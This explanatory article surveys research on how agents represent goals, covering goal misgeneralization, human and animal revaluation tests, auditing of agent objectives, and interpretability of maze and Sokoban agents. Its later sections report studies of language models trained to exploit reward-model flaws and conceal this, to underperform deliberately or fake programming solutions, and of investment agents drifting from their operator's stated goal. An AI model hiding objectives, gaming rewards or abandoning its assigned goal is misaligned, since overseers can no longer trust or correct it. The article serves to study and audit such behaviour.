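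The researchers tested this in three maze games, varying the share of levels that distinguished the right goal from the wrong one. Ordinary training needed such levels to make up about 10 percent of the total in two games and 1 percent in the third. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, every regret-based method succeeded with 1 percent. The most advanced method succeeded in all three games with as little as 0.001 percent, but it had access to the exact best return for every level. When it had to estimate these returns in the game with keys and chests, it did worse than ordinary training.

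The agents that Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied had no goal input either, but the same theorem applies to agents that do, because the input can count as part of the level. Suppose a delivery robot's input names the kitchen in 99 percent of its training runs and the office in the rest. A policy that always goes to the kitchen would lose at most 1 percent of the best possible return, so training might never teach the robot to use its input. Developers can reduce this risk by training on many situations where only the input determines the right destination. They also need reliable rewards for those situations, which the researchers assume.

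An agent that chooses its own intermediate targets can also fail by choosing one it can't reach. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that a component that estimates whether targets are feasible can reduce goal misgeneralization by rejecting infeasible ones. Even with such a component, the goal a person typed in would reveal little about which intermediate targets the agent chose.

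### Prompting a humanoid robot

Forward-backward representations accept a much wider range of goals than a single destination, because the vector z can stand for many kinds of reward. FB-CPR (Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2025) used this method to control a simulated humanoid. *BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) adapted it for a real robot, the Unitree G1.

A person can prompt BFM-Zero with a reward function, a pose or a recorded motion. For rewards and poses, the system computes z in the usual way for forward-backward representations. The reward calculation uses a large sample of stored states. For a recorded motion, the system adds up the B vectors of the next few frames and keeps updating z as the motion proceeds. For all three kinds of prompt, the same policy network turns z and the robot's recent sensor readings into commands for its 29 joints.

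Li and colleagues trained the system entirely in simulation, with 1,024 robots running in parallel for a total of about 192 million steps. They varied the robots' mass and friction and pushed them so the policy would cope with differences between the simulator and the real world. They also used 2.4 hours of recorded human movement.

Li and colleagues tested the system on unfamiliar goals, using 175 motions and 10 poses from a different collection of recordings. In simulation, it followed the new motions about as accurately as those it had trained on. Its error on poses rose from 1.10 to 1.47, or from about 12 to 16 degrees per joint if the error is spread evenly. The researchers caution against comparing the two collections directly, since the new poses may be harder. The new goals were still ordinary human movements, so the test went only modestly beyond the training range.

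On the real robot, one trained model followed recorded walks and dances, moved between poses and responded to rewards for speed, height and arm position. It could combine rewards, for example by walking backwards with its arms raised. Most of these tests were demonstrations without measurements. On six recorded motions, the average error was 1.14 on the real robot (about 12 degrees per joint) and 0.80 in simulation (about 9 degrees). Changing the input z clearly changed what the robot did without retraining, which is good evidence that its behaviour follows the input across varied tasks.

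But z is an imperfect record of what the person wanted. It depends on which stored states the system samples, and the same arm-raising reward produced several different behaviours when the samples changed. When the reward was for standing still, a few of the resulting vectors worked very poorly. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that the usual formula for z can miss much better behaviour that the policy can already produce. The paper's method adjusts z without retraining the networks, and it outperformed FB-CPR on a simulated humanoid.

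Adjusting z can also compensate for changed dynamics. Li and colleagues attached a 4-kilogram weight to the robot's torso and asked it to stand on one leg. With the z computed from the pose, the robot lost its balance and hit something within five seconds. With a z found by further search, it balanced for more than 15 seconds. An inspector who compared the two vectors would have seen a different goal, although the intended task was the same. Recording the original pose or reward function alongside z would prevent this confusion.

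### Preferences that the prompt leaves out

BFM-Zero's policy doesn't simply maximise the reward that z represents. During training, it learns to choose actions that maximise

F·z + α_D Q_D + α_R Q_R.

The first term is the predicted return for the requested task. Q_D predicts how human the robot's future movements will look, as scored by a network that learns to distinguish recorded human movements from the robot's own. Q_R predicts penalties for things like straining the joints, slipping and jerky commands. Li and colleagues set α_D to 0.05 and α_R to 0.02.

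Suppose someone asks the robot to cross a room, and F·z is 10 for hopping and 9.5 for walking. If Q_D is 5 for hopping and 25 for walking, and the penalties are equal, the totals before penalties are 10.25 and 10.75. The policy learns to walk, although hopping would earn more of the requested reward. Training has built this preference into the policy's weights rather than into z, so the user can't remove it by choosing a different z.

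The preference for human-like movement may well be desirable in a robot that works near people, and the penalties were essential because the real robot became highly unstable without them. In simulation, however, removing the penalties barely changed the scores and sometimes improved them. A developer who tested only whether the simulated robot performed the task specified by z could therefore have missed tendencies that the real robot needed to stay upright.

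Other methods build in a preference for familiar behaviour more directly. Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, found that forward-backward representations often predicted negative numbers of future visits, which are impossible. They blame this partly on training that evaluates actions missing from the recorded data. Their method, BREEZE, keeps the policy close to those recordings:

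π(a|s) ∝ μ(a|s) exp(α A),

where μ(a|s) is how often the recorded agent took the action, A is the action's advantage for the requested task, and α sets how much that advantage counts. Suppose the recorded agent turned left 90 percent of the time and right 10 percent. With α = 1, even if turning right is better for the requested task by 1 unit, this policy still turns left about 77 percent of the time. BREEZE then samples several actions and takes the one with the highest F·z, which reduces the effect of old habits but still makes it unlikely to choose something the recordings never contained. Two agents with identical goal inputs could behave differently because they learned from different recordings.

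In one test of BFM-Zero, Li and colleagues told the robot to stand with its arms stretched out to the sides and then gave it a hard shove. It pulled in its arms, took several quick running steps, slowed down and stretched out its arms again. The goal input, z, stayed the same throughout. If the robot had run into a bystander, a log of its goal inputs would have contained only a request to stand still.

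## Evidence from people and animals

Nobody can look up what a rat or a person is pursuing, the way an operator can look up a robot's goal input. Psychologists have to infer from behaviour whether a brain stores its predictions about the world separately from reward. They do this with revaluation tests, which change one part of a familiar task and check whether the learner's choices adjust without full relearning. The same tests work on artificial agents.

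*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) traces the logic of these tests to Edward Tolman's experiments with rats in mazes. In a latent learning experiment, a rat explores a maze without food, and the experimenter later puts food in one place. In a detour experiment, a rat that knows the shortest route to food finds that route blocked. In either case, a rat that had learned only a value for each turn would need many more trips to adjust. Animals sometimes fail to adjust, which looks like habit. In other circumstances they choose correctly on the first try, so they must have stored more than values.

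### The three tests

Suppose a hall has two doors. The left door leads to a room with passages to box A, which holds €2, and box B, which is empty. The right door leads to a room with a passage to box C, which holds €5. A person learns to go right. In each of the three tests, the experimenter then changes something and lets the person discover the change by starting in the two rooms, never in the hall. The person then starts in the hall again and picks a door. The left door is now the better choice.

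| Test | Change | Learner with stored values only | Learner with a successor representation | Learner with a one-step model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward revaluation | Box A now holds €10 | Goes right | Goes left | Goes left |
| Transition revaluation | The passages to A and C now lead to each other's boxes | Goes right | Goes right | Goes left |
| Policy revaluation | Box B now holds €10 | Goes right | Goes right | Goes left |

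A learner with a successor representation has learned that going left leads to box A. This is still true in the first test but not in the second. In the third, the learner overlooks box B, just as the agent in the maze with three exits overlooked the best exit.

### How people do on the tests

Ida Momennejad and colleagues ran these tests on people in 2017. In their first experiment, 58 participants watched sequences of three pictures that ended in rewards, then rated which first picture led to the larger reward. Swapping the rewards changed their ratings more than swapping the links between pictures did, and participants took longer to answer when the links had changed.

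The second experiment, in which 88 participants guided a character through the rooms of a castle, added a policy revaluation test. The odds that participants correctly changed their first move were about 2.2 times as high after a change in reward as after a change in transitions, and 1.9 times as high as in the policy test. The policy result helps to rule out the alternative that people plan with a one-step model but learn about transitions more slowly than about rewards, because such people would have done well on the policy test, where only a reward changed.

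But participants adjusted to all three changes to some extent, which a pure successor representation can't explain. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people combine a successor representation with a one-step model. Russek and colleagues describe two other ways to get a similar result. The brain could update its successor representation while making a choice, or it could replay past experiences during rest and learn from them.

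The results may not require a successor representation, because other ways of storing knowledge can produce the same behaviour on these tests. In *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, Giallanza, Campbell and Cohen (2024) used a network that stores individual experiences together with their context to reproduce the pattern from the first experiment. When the network is shown a picture again, it retrieves the experiences that best match the picture and the present context.

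### A larger study with a different result

*The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues, 2026) extended the castle experiment to 520 people who drink alcohol. The fairest comparison with the earlier study is a group of 130 low-risk drinkers who searched for hidden cash in a virtual apartment with ten locations and four routes. Participants first made 24 trips from the start, and the experimenters chose the route on the first four so that everyone tried each route once. Participants then made nine trips from the middle, which showed them the change, and five more from the start, which tested whether they had adjusted.

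The study also included a test in which a reward appeared in a previously empty place on a familiar route. In a control condition, the best route stayed the same, so any change of route was a mistake.

| Change | Castle, 88 people | Apartment, 130 people |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Best result | Much better than control |
| New reward on a familiar route | Not tested | About as good as for reward |
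| Transition | Worse than for reward, better than control | No better than control |
| Policy | Worse than for reward, better than control | About as good as for reward |

The gap between rewards and transitions was even clearer than in the 2017 study. But these participants passed the policy test, which an ordinary successor representation should have failed.

Musial and colleagues consider two explanations. Participants may have planned with a one-step model that learned links slowly, the alternative that the castle experiment seemed to rule out. Or they may have used a successor representation that treated every route as equally likely, perhaps because the first four trips had covered each route once. The predictions of such a representation, like the spectral agent's, would not go out of date when a new reward appeared.

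The researchers favour the second explanation. It fitted the choices slightly better, and participants answered faster after a change in transitions (about 529 milliseconds) than in the policy test (596), although a planner should have needed as much calculation for both. But they acknowledge that the data are inconclusive and that they thought of this explanation only after seeing the results. To test it, they suggest giving people more trips from the middle after the links change. A slow one-step model would gradually learn the new links and pass the test, while a successor representation would keep failing.

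Other participants collected drinks in a virtual bar. Their advantage in reward revaluation over transition revaluation was much smaller, whether they were high-risk or low-risk drinkers. In the researchers' best-fitting model, this came from greater reliance on stored values. People may therefore use predictions that are separate from reward in one setting and depend more on habit in another, even when the tasks have the same structure.

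### How goals change the brain's maps

These experiments test choices, but recordings from neurons can show more directly whether rewards alter the brain's map of an animal's surroundings. Much of this work concerns grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex that fire when the animal is at regularly spaced locations, which form a hexagonal pattern. This regularity suggested that grid cells measure distance the same way everywhere, regardless of what the animal wants.

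In *The entorhinal cognitive map is attracted to goals* (2019), Boccara, Nardin and colleagues recorded from four rats that learned three new reward locations each day. Many of the places where grid cells fired moved towards the rewards, and Boccara and colleagues describe this distortion of the map as long-lasting. Place cells, hippocampal neurons that typically fire in a particular place, also shifted, but Medical Xpress (2019) reports that they reset overnight while the grid cells kept their distorted pattern. In another rat experiment, *Remembered reward locations restructure entorhinal spatial maps* (2019) found that the entorhinal map changed to include a learned reward location, which made it easier to work out the animal's position near that location from its neurons.

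*A flexible hippocampal population code for experience relative to reward* reports that when experimenters moved a reward along a track, the firing locations of some place cells moved with it. These included cells that fired more than 50 centimetres from the reward. Other place cells kept firing at the same point on the track. The hippocampus apparently keeps two representations, one of the animal's position on the track and one of its position relative to the reward.

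But a reward also changes behaviour. O'Keefe and Krupic (2021) point out in *Do hippocampal pyramidal cells respond to nonspatial stimuli?* that introducing a goal alters where an animal goes, which way it faces and how fast it moves, so researchers get a different sample of its neural activity. The place cell studies they review also report conflicting results. In one, reversing the goal in a plus-shaped maze left the cells' firing locations unchanged. In another, up to 20 percent of cells in one part of the hippocampus represented new goals, while a neighbouring part did not reorganise in this way.

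Behaviour can shape a map even when an animal or agent learns it without reward. In *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026) let simulated agents explore a maze for 50 unrewarded trials before introducing a reward. Agents whose unrewarded trials had ended at the future reward location then learned faster than agents that had simply wandered. The two groups' successor representations differed because the agents had visited different places.

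A distorted map is therefore weak evidence that reward directly changes what the brain predicts. In an artificial agent, direct and indirect effects of reward call for different remedies. Developers can keep reward out of the errors that train the agent's dynamics model, but they would also have to control where the agent explores to keep its goal from influencing the data.

### A map built around one goal

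A predictive map that depends on an old goal could also make behaviour hard to change. Shimomura, Kato and Morita (2021), in *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*, modelled a person who for years has followed the same ten steps from the office to a drink at a pub. Over that time, the person's predictive map, a successor representation, has shrunk to one number per step, the discounted expectation of reaching the drink. Multiplying this number by a weight w gives the step's value. In the main version of the model, the map is fixed and only the weight can change.

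With a discount factor of 0.97 and a drink worth 1, the first step has a value of 0.97⁹, or 0.76. If the person tries to resist and hesitates at each step with a probability of 75 percent, reaching the pub takes much longer, and the true value of the first step falls to about 0.35. If w stays at 1, the person overvalues the first step. Lowering w to 0.46 would correct that, but the person would then expect the drink to be worth only 0.46 and find it surprisingly good every time, so no single weight gives the right value for both the first step and the drink.

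In the simulations, w settled at a compromise, and the drink kept producing a large positive surprise. The researchers compare this to how addictive drugs may affect dopamine, a chemical that many neuroscientists think signals the difference between expected and received reward. A punishment after the drink never changed w, because the map contained no path from the punishment back to the drink. An ordinary learner would have learned to avoid the whole sequence.

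The model is a hypothesis about addiction, and Musial and colleagues found no clear support for it. If drinkers relied on a map reduced to familiar goals, they should have adjusted poorly when a reward appeared in a place that had never contained one. High-risk drinkers did not adjust poorly, even in the virtual bar. The test was limited because participants learned each environment in 24 trips, whereas the model concerns maps that people form over years.

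The model illustrates a risk for separated agents, whether or not it explains addiction well. If an agent's map has kept only what mattered for one goal, changing the reward weight may not correct the agent's behavior.

### Separate values for different needs

An animal's goals often change without any new experience of reward. *Reward Bases* describes an experiment in which rats learned that one lever signalled sugar juice and another signalled extremely unpleasant salt water. Researchers then put the rats in a state like salt deprivation, which was new to them, and the rats immediately approached the salt lever. A learner that stored a single value for each lever would have kept avoiding the salt lever until it tasted the salt water again.

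A planner or a successor representation could explain this, but *Reward Bases* proposes something simpler. The brain learns a separate value function Vᵢ for each type of reward, such as food, water or salt, and weights it by the current need mᵢ:

V = m₁V₁ + m₂V₂ + … .

Suppose the sugar lever predicts one unit of sugar and the salt lever one unit of salt. With weights of 1 for sugar and −1 for salt, the levers are worth 1 and −1. If salt deprivation raises the salt weight to 2, the salt lever is immediately worth 2 and the rat approaches it.

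This requires much less memory than a successor representation. For 1,000 states and three types of reward, the brain would store 3,000 values instead of a table with a million entries. The weights are also easier to interpret than weights over learned features, because each one corresponds to a known need.

However, each Vᵢ still combines reward with dynamics. If a door closes, the animal has to relearn the values for food, water and salt separately. It also can't immediately value a type of reward for which it has no value function. Like a successor representation, the values depend on the animal's old policy, so they can become outdated when its needs change.

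Direct evidence from neurons is limited. *Reward Bases* predicts that some dopamine neurons should respond more to one type of reward than to another. A reanalysis of 19 neurons from one monkey found that some responded most to signals of banana and others to signals of juice, in addition to responding to how much the monkey valued each reward. The paper calls this test preliminary.

### Using the tests on artificial agents

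The revaluation tests can also be used on artificial agents because the expected failures follow from what a learner stores, whether it is a brain or a program. But the human results, such as people passing the policy test in a virtual apartment, are no reason to expect the same result from a particular trained network.

How quickly an agent recovers from a change in rewards also depends on where it uses its predictions. *A neural network model combining the successor representation and actor-critic methods* tested simulated agents by swapping the locations of a reward and a punishment. Agents recovered fastest when only the critic, which estimates values, used a successor representation. When only the actor, which chooses actions, used one, 148 of 500 runs ended before the agent reached the new reward location 20 times, compared with at most five runs in each of the other combinations. Unlike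 the human participants, these agents could relearn from the start of the task, so the experiment measured how quickly they recovered, not whether they adjusted at once.

A failed test can also be hard to interpret. In simulations by Musial and colleagues, learners with an ordinary successor representation showed the expected pattern only when they discounted future rewards heavily. With weak discounting they failed every test, just like learners that stored only values. Before using revaluation on a trained agent, auditors should therefore run the same task on simple agents of known design, with a range of discount factors.

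## Auditing the goals of separated and undivided agents

An auditor can do more with an artificial agent than a psychologist can with a rat, because the auditor can inspect the agent's internals, copy it and edit the copy. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed using people's feedback to train a reward model, which then supplies the rewards that train the agent. They expected a separate reward function to make the auditor's job much easier, arguing that if people understand the reward function, "we know what the agent is optimizing for".

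That is true of the training process, but the finished agent may still act on an outdated value function or on features whose meaning has changed. An auditor therefore has to check several components separately.

### Checking a separated agent

The auditor should start by listing every component that affects the agent's choices. For a planner like MuZero, these include the reward predictor, the value function and the search prior, which favours some plans over others. A Dreamer-type agent also has an actor. The auditor can find these components in the code and measure their influence by disabling them one at a time.

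*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* points out that developers of such agents can locate a value function in memory even if they can't interpret it. It also argues that a planner generally doesn't aim for the reward signal itself, because it plans with learned estimates of reward and value. Listing the components keeps the auditor from inspecting the wrong one, but it doesn't show what any of them favours. An auditor who relies on the list can also miss a preference in a component whose label doesn't suggest one, such as a dynamics model that always predicts good results for one route.

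Next, the auditor should save the objective and the feature encoder together for every version of the agent, since reward weights mean little without their encoder. A digital fingerprint of both files will reveal any change, including an unauthorised one. But if the encoder keeps learning, the fingerprint changes with every update and doesn't show whether the update changed the goal.

An auditor can check for changes in an agent's reward function by storing a fixed set of images or recordings of important situations and computing the reward for each one with every new version of the agent. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) compare a short test of an agent's values to a driving test. They prove that, under some conditions, a fixed number of questions can verify alignment across infinitely many environments. Their exact results assume a rational agent,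 so they may not apply to one that plans with an outdated value function.

Reference scores detect feature drift only in situations like those in the reference set, and an agent that searches for high rewards may find situations that the auditor never thought of. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) addresses this problem in language-model training by using one model, the Hacker, to look for answers that the reward model overrates. A second model, the Auditor, learns to recognise these answers from the reward model's internal features, because good and exploitative answers can both score highly. A robot's auditor could use a similar search to find situations to add to the reference set.

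The auditor also can't tell from the scores whether the agent acts on them. To test that, the auditor can change the reward in a copy of the agent and see whether its behaviour changes to match. This revaluation test exposes an actor, value function or search prior that still serves the old reward. With a goal-conditioned policy, the auditor would change the goal input instead. *EVOKE* (2026) uses such goal changes to train language-model agents. It keeps the situation, history and available actions fixed and replaces only the goal, because an agent that has seen each situation with only one goal can succeed out of habit.

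An agent may pass this test and still fail in conditions the auditor didn't try. Bellot and colleagues' theorem about the medical AI implies that past behaviour is more likely to rule out a decision under a new condition if that condition was common in training. Auditors should therefore focus on conditions that were rare in training but are likely after release. The test also can't detect a feature encoder that doesn't distinguish coins from bottle caps, since the agent would pursue both under either reward.

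The last check compares the actor's choices with those of a planner that uses the stored objective and searches much further ahead. Frequent disagreement suggests that the actor has fallen behind the objective, although the long search may instead have exploited an error in the dynamics model. Running both plans in a simulator would show which earns more reward. Agreement can also mislead, because the actor and the planner share an encoder and a dynamics model. If the model wrongly predicts that a corridor leads to a blue room, both will act on the same mistake.

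### A small audit with unchanged weights

Suppose a delivery robot has two features with reward weights w = (4, −2). Its encoder has kept learning since release, and an auditor scores four reference situations with the old and new versions of the encoder.

| Reference situation | Old features | New features | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel left at the right door | (1, 0) | (0.9, 0.1) | 4 | 3.4 |
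| Parcel left at the wrong door | (0.2, 0.4) | (0.8, 0.1) | 0 | 3 |
| Robot waits | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Robot bumps into a person | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | −4 | −4 |

The fingerprint of w is unchanged. The right door still has the highest score and bumping into someone the lowest, so an auditor who looked only at the best and worst outcomes would approve the update. But the right door now scores only 0.4 higher than the wrong one, down from 4.

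Suppose that γ = 0.9, an episode ends when the robot puts down its parcel, and the robot is standing at the wrong door. If the right door is one step away, going there is worth 3.4 × 0.9, or 3.06, which is slightly more than the 3 available now. If it is two steps away, going there is worth 2.75. The new version will therefore leave the parcel at the wrong door whenever the right one is two or more steps away, while the old version would have carried it any distance. Comparing the actor with a planner wouldn't reveal the problem, because both would use the new features.

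The auditor could try to repair the objective by refitting the weights. The weights (40, −320) restore the original scores of 4 and 0 for the two doors, but they give bumping into a person a score of −640 instead of −4. The robot might then stay still whenever anyone was nearby. Retraining the encoder to tell the doors apart again would be a better repair.

Some changes in the scores are harmless. If all of them doubled, the robot would behave as before. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced the EPIC distance, which is zero for reward functions that differ only in such harmless ways, including potential-based shaping. It compares two reward functions without training an agent on either, and it gives an upper limit on how much return an agent could lose by optimising one instead of the other.

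Unlike EPIC, *STARC* (2023) takes the environment's dynamics into account, and its distances follow the worst possible loss more closely. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) argues that the best versions of STARC need value functions, which can take about as much computation to learn as a policy. If the auditor of a separated agent calculates the distance with the agent's own dynamics model, errors in that model could also hide a change in the objective.

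Developers could also design the objective so that auditors can read it. "Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading" suggests training dozens of separate assessments, such as how likely a plan is to lead to eating a lot of food, and combining them in a short, readable function. An auditor could then test the delivery robot's estimate of "parcel at the right door" on its own. The assessments would still be learned and could drift, but the auditor would know what each was supposed to mean.

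### Hidden objectives in language models

Auditors can't run most of these checks on a deployed language model because it normally doesn't include the reward model used to train it. Developers can test that reward model on reference answers, but the scores show what training encouraged, which may differ from what the language model learned to pursue.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors can find such an objective. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models and to hide this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three detected the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

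Two techniques from that study exploit the limits of concealment training. In one, the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. In the other, the auditor removes the chat format and lets the model continue a piece of text. Training a model to keep a secret when it answers as an assistant may not teach it to keep the secret in either of these cases.

The result shows that an audit of an undivided agent can succeed, but four teams and one model are too few to estimate how often. In another auditing game, run by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, black-box access (seeing only a model's inputs and outputs) was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. Such games are also hard to repeat because the participants learn the answer.

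Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess, using one of two methods for each.

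The investigator made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools, and an attempt succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. Some of the tools came with a helper model that wrote many varied prompts.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
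| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

Without the helper, the same three prompting tools were no better than ordinary chat. Tools that read or changed the model's internal activations raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by nearly 4 points on models with the stronger training against confessing. The "more honest" models often admitted to faults they didn't have, so the investigator followed false leads.

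Useful internal evidence didn't always lead to the right answer. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into features people can often interpret, found features related to competitive programming in the model that faked programming solutions. But the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. An auditor of a separated agent would at least know which component to examine. But all the models in AuditBench are undivided, so the benchmark can't show how much this would help.

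Real audits may also succeed less often than the reported success rates suggest. Sheshadri and colleagues note that this kind of narrow training leaves unusually clear traces, and objectives that emerge during ordinary training may be more diffuse. Some of the 14 behaviours, such as becoming more cheerful as a conversation continues, are closer to habits than to goals.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) reports a much higher figure. It gives a language model a second, honest persona that reviews what the main one has done. On a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit and conceal reward flaws, this persona detected the concealed exploits with 96 percent accuracy and could name the particular flaw. This was a narrower test than a blind audit, because the researchers already knew what kind of misconduct to look for. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) finds another limitation of automated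 audits, which is that what the auditor elicits can depend on the context it receives.

### Goal drift in language-model agents

A language model agent usually has a written goal in its system prompt, the instructions its operator supplies before the work begins. As with other goal inputs, researchers need to measure whether the agent's behaviour keeps following that goal.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions, and it could not do both with the available stocks. The agent then received emails and news articles that promoted the other goal but did not instruct it to change. All four models drifted to some degree. When the prompt only stated that the goal was profit, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 on a scale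 from 0 to 1. A prompt that told the agent to ignore everything else reduced drift considerably. With that prompt, the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the short units of text that a model processes).

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models and measured drift at each step as

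0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that fit the goal − money in stocks that conflict with it) / total budget.

If the agent invests its whole budget, the score is the share in conflicting stocks, so an agent with 30 percent in them scores 0.3. Over 30 steps of pressure, every model except the older GPT-4o mini stayed at or near zero.

This resistance was fragile. When the models took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already moved away from its assigned goal, many of them continued to drift, although the correct goal was still in the system prompt. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. In some runs, models put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt required the agent to use the total budget. Unclear instructions may have been part of the problem, since GPT-5-mini performed perfectly once the prompt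 explicitly mentioned existing holdings.

Another of their experiments resembles the revaluation check for separated agents. After the agents had spent 15 steps maximising profits, the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt to minimising emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, while the version of Sonnet that reasons before acting usually switched. An operator who read the edited prompt would have been wrong about what two of these agents were doing.

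The models' weights did not change in these experiments, so the drift came entirely from the text in their context. The stored objective stayed fixed and readable, but the agent's behaviour stopped following it. The newest models in the study date from 2025, and current ones may well be more reliable. An auditor should still test an agent partway through a long task, with a realistic history of mistakes, because an agent that has just started may behave much better.

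### A goal signal inside a maze-solving network

An undivided agent may also have an internal signal for its goal, even though nobody designed one. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for such a signal in an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top right part of the maze. When it was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the top right corner.

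They first tested whether these choices were predictable. In about 5,000 mazes where the agent had to choose between the two destinations, it reached the cheese 71.4 percent of the time. A simple statistical model predicted its choice with 82.4 percent accuracy from three distances, including how far the cheese was from the point where the paths divided. The agent was more likely to go for the cheese when it was close in a straight line, even after accounting for path length.

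The researchers then examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to the maze. Eleven of the channels were active where the cheese was. To test whether these channels affected the agent's choices, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with activations from another maze. The agent's preferred move at the dividing point changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 percent when it was in the same place.

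They could also redirect the agent by setting one activation out of 32,768 to a high value, which often made it walk towards the matching part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. But some places were much harder to send it to than others, especially those far from its usual path to the top right. Editing all eleven channels worked only slightly better than editing one, and moving the actual cheese worked better than either. The network must therefore contain cheese-seeking mechanisms that the researchers hadn't found.

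Reading these channels would show where the agent had detected cheese, but not whether it would go there. The channels work more like a goal input than a reward function, and the competing preference for the corner is elsewhere in the network.

### Plans inside Sokoban agents

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so a careless move may make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in dynamics model or search. Its network, a DRC, repeats its calculations several times before each move.

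The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict from the agent's activations, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off that square and in which direction. Together, the predictions often formed complete routes from boxes to targets. The routes improved when the agent had extra time to compute, and the agent sometimes abandoned a route that wouldn't work.

The researchers tested whether the agent used these plans by editing them. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then changed the activations to favour the long route. Depending on the layer, the agent took the long route in 90 to 99 percent of cases when the edit concerned its own path, and in 56 to 81 percent when it concerned a box's path. Random edits of similar size succeeded in 4 to 34 percent of cases.

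*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler way to read a similar agent. Of its 96 channels, 59 directly represent planned moves. Erasing what these channels carried over from the previous step reduced the share of puzzles the agent solved by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37. The weights connecting the channels encode part of a dynamics model, since they extend a planned route to the square where each move would lead. The same mechanisms appeared in four other networks with different random starting points.

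Taufeeque and colleagues also compared what the agent had learned to value with its training reward, which deducted 0.1 for every step. They argue that the strength of a planned route works somewhat like a value but doesn't depend on the route's length. The agent still tends to take short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the first strong route suppresses the others. The researchers used this knowledge to make the agent take the longer of two paths. An inspector who read only the routes' strengths would wrongly conclude that the agent had no preference for short ones.

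These agents show that researchers can read some of an agent's plans and predictions even when its designers didn't separate learned dynamics from reward. Reading them took careful work on small networks, and it helped that the researchers knew the rules of the game and what a plan would look like. Early evidence suggests something similar in larger models. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), researchers decoded a rough map of a grid, including the goal's approximate position, from a language model moving through it. The model's actions were broadly consistent with that map.

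### Retargeting a search

Auditors might be able to replace an undivided agent's goal if they could find both the goal and a search process inside the agent. Wentworth proposes this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. Developers would find the AI's internal concept for what they want it to pursue, such as the user's intentions, then find the process that searches for plans and rewire it to aim at that concept. This would, in effect, turn the agent into a separated one after training.

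The proposal assumes that the AI has a usable concept of the target and a general search process that can work towards different goals. Wentworth acknowledges that either assumption could fail. An ontological crisis could also make the target meaningless, and developers might have to repeat the rewiring throughout training. He doesn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

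In the discussion under the essay, one critic doubts that trained systems will rely mainly on a general search, because searching through many plans takes a lot of computation. If a system considers ten plans and picks the best, its behaviour depends mostly on how it generated those ten, so changing the criterion for the final choice would have little effect.

Wentworth replies that a search can use shortcuts that work for many goals. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance to a destination is a helpful guide wherever the destination is, and a program can derive it by ignoring the walls. People also use the same general abilities for very different tasks, such as finding housing at short notice and organising online events.

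Another commenter gives the chess program Stockfish as a counterexample. Its search could in principle pursue any goal, such as having as many pawns as possible, but its strength also depends on highly specialised methods for judging who is likely to win. Those methods and its tables of solved endgames would be useless for the new goal, so a retargeted Stockfish would be much worse at it than it was at winning.

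The existing experiments favor the critics. Mini and colleagues could redirect their agent only partly, and MuZero's search did badly without its learned policy and value function. The Sokoban agent's planned routes are easier to redirect, but editing them changed how the agent reached its goal, not the goal itself.

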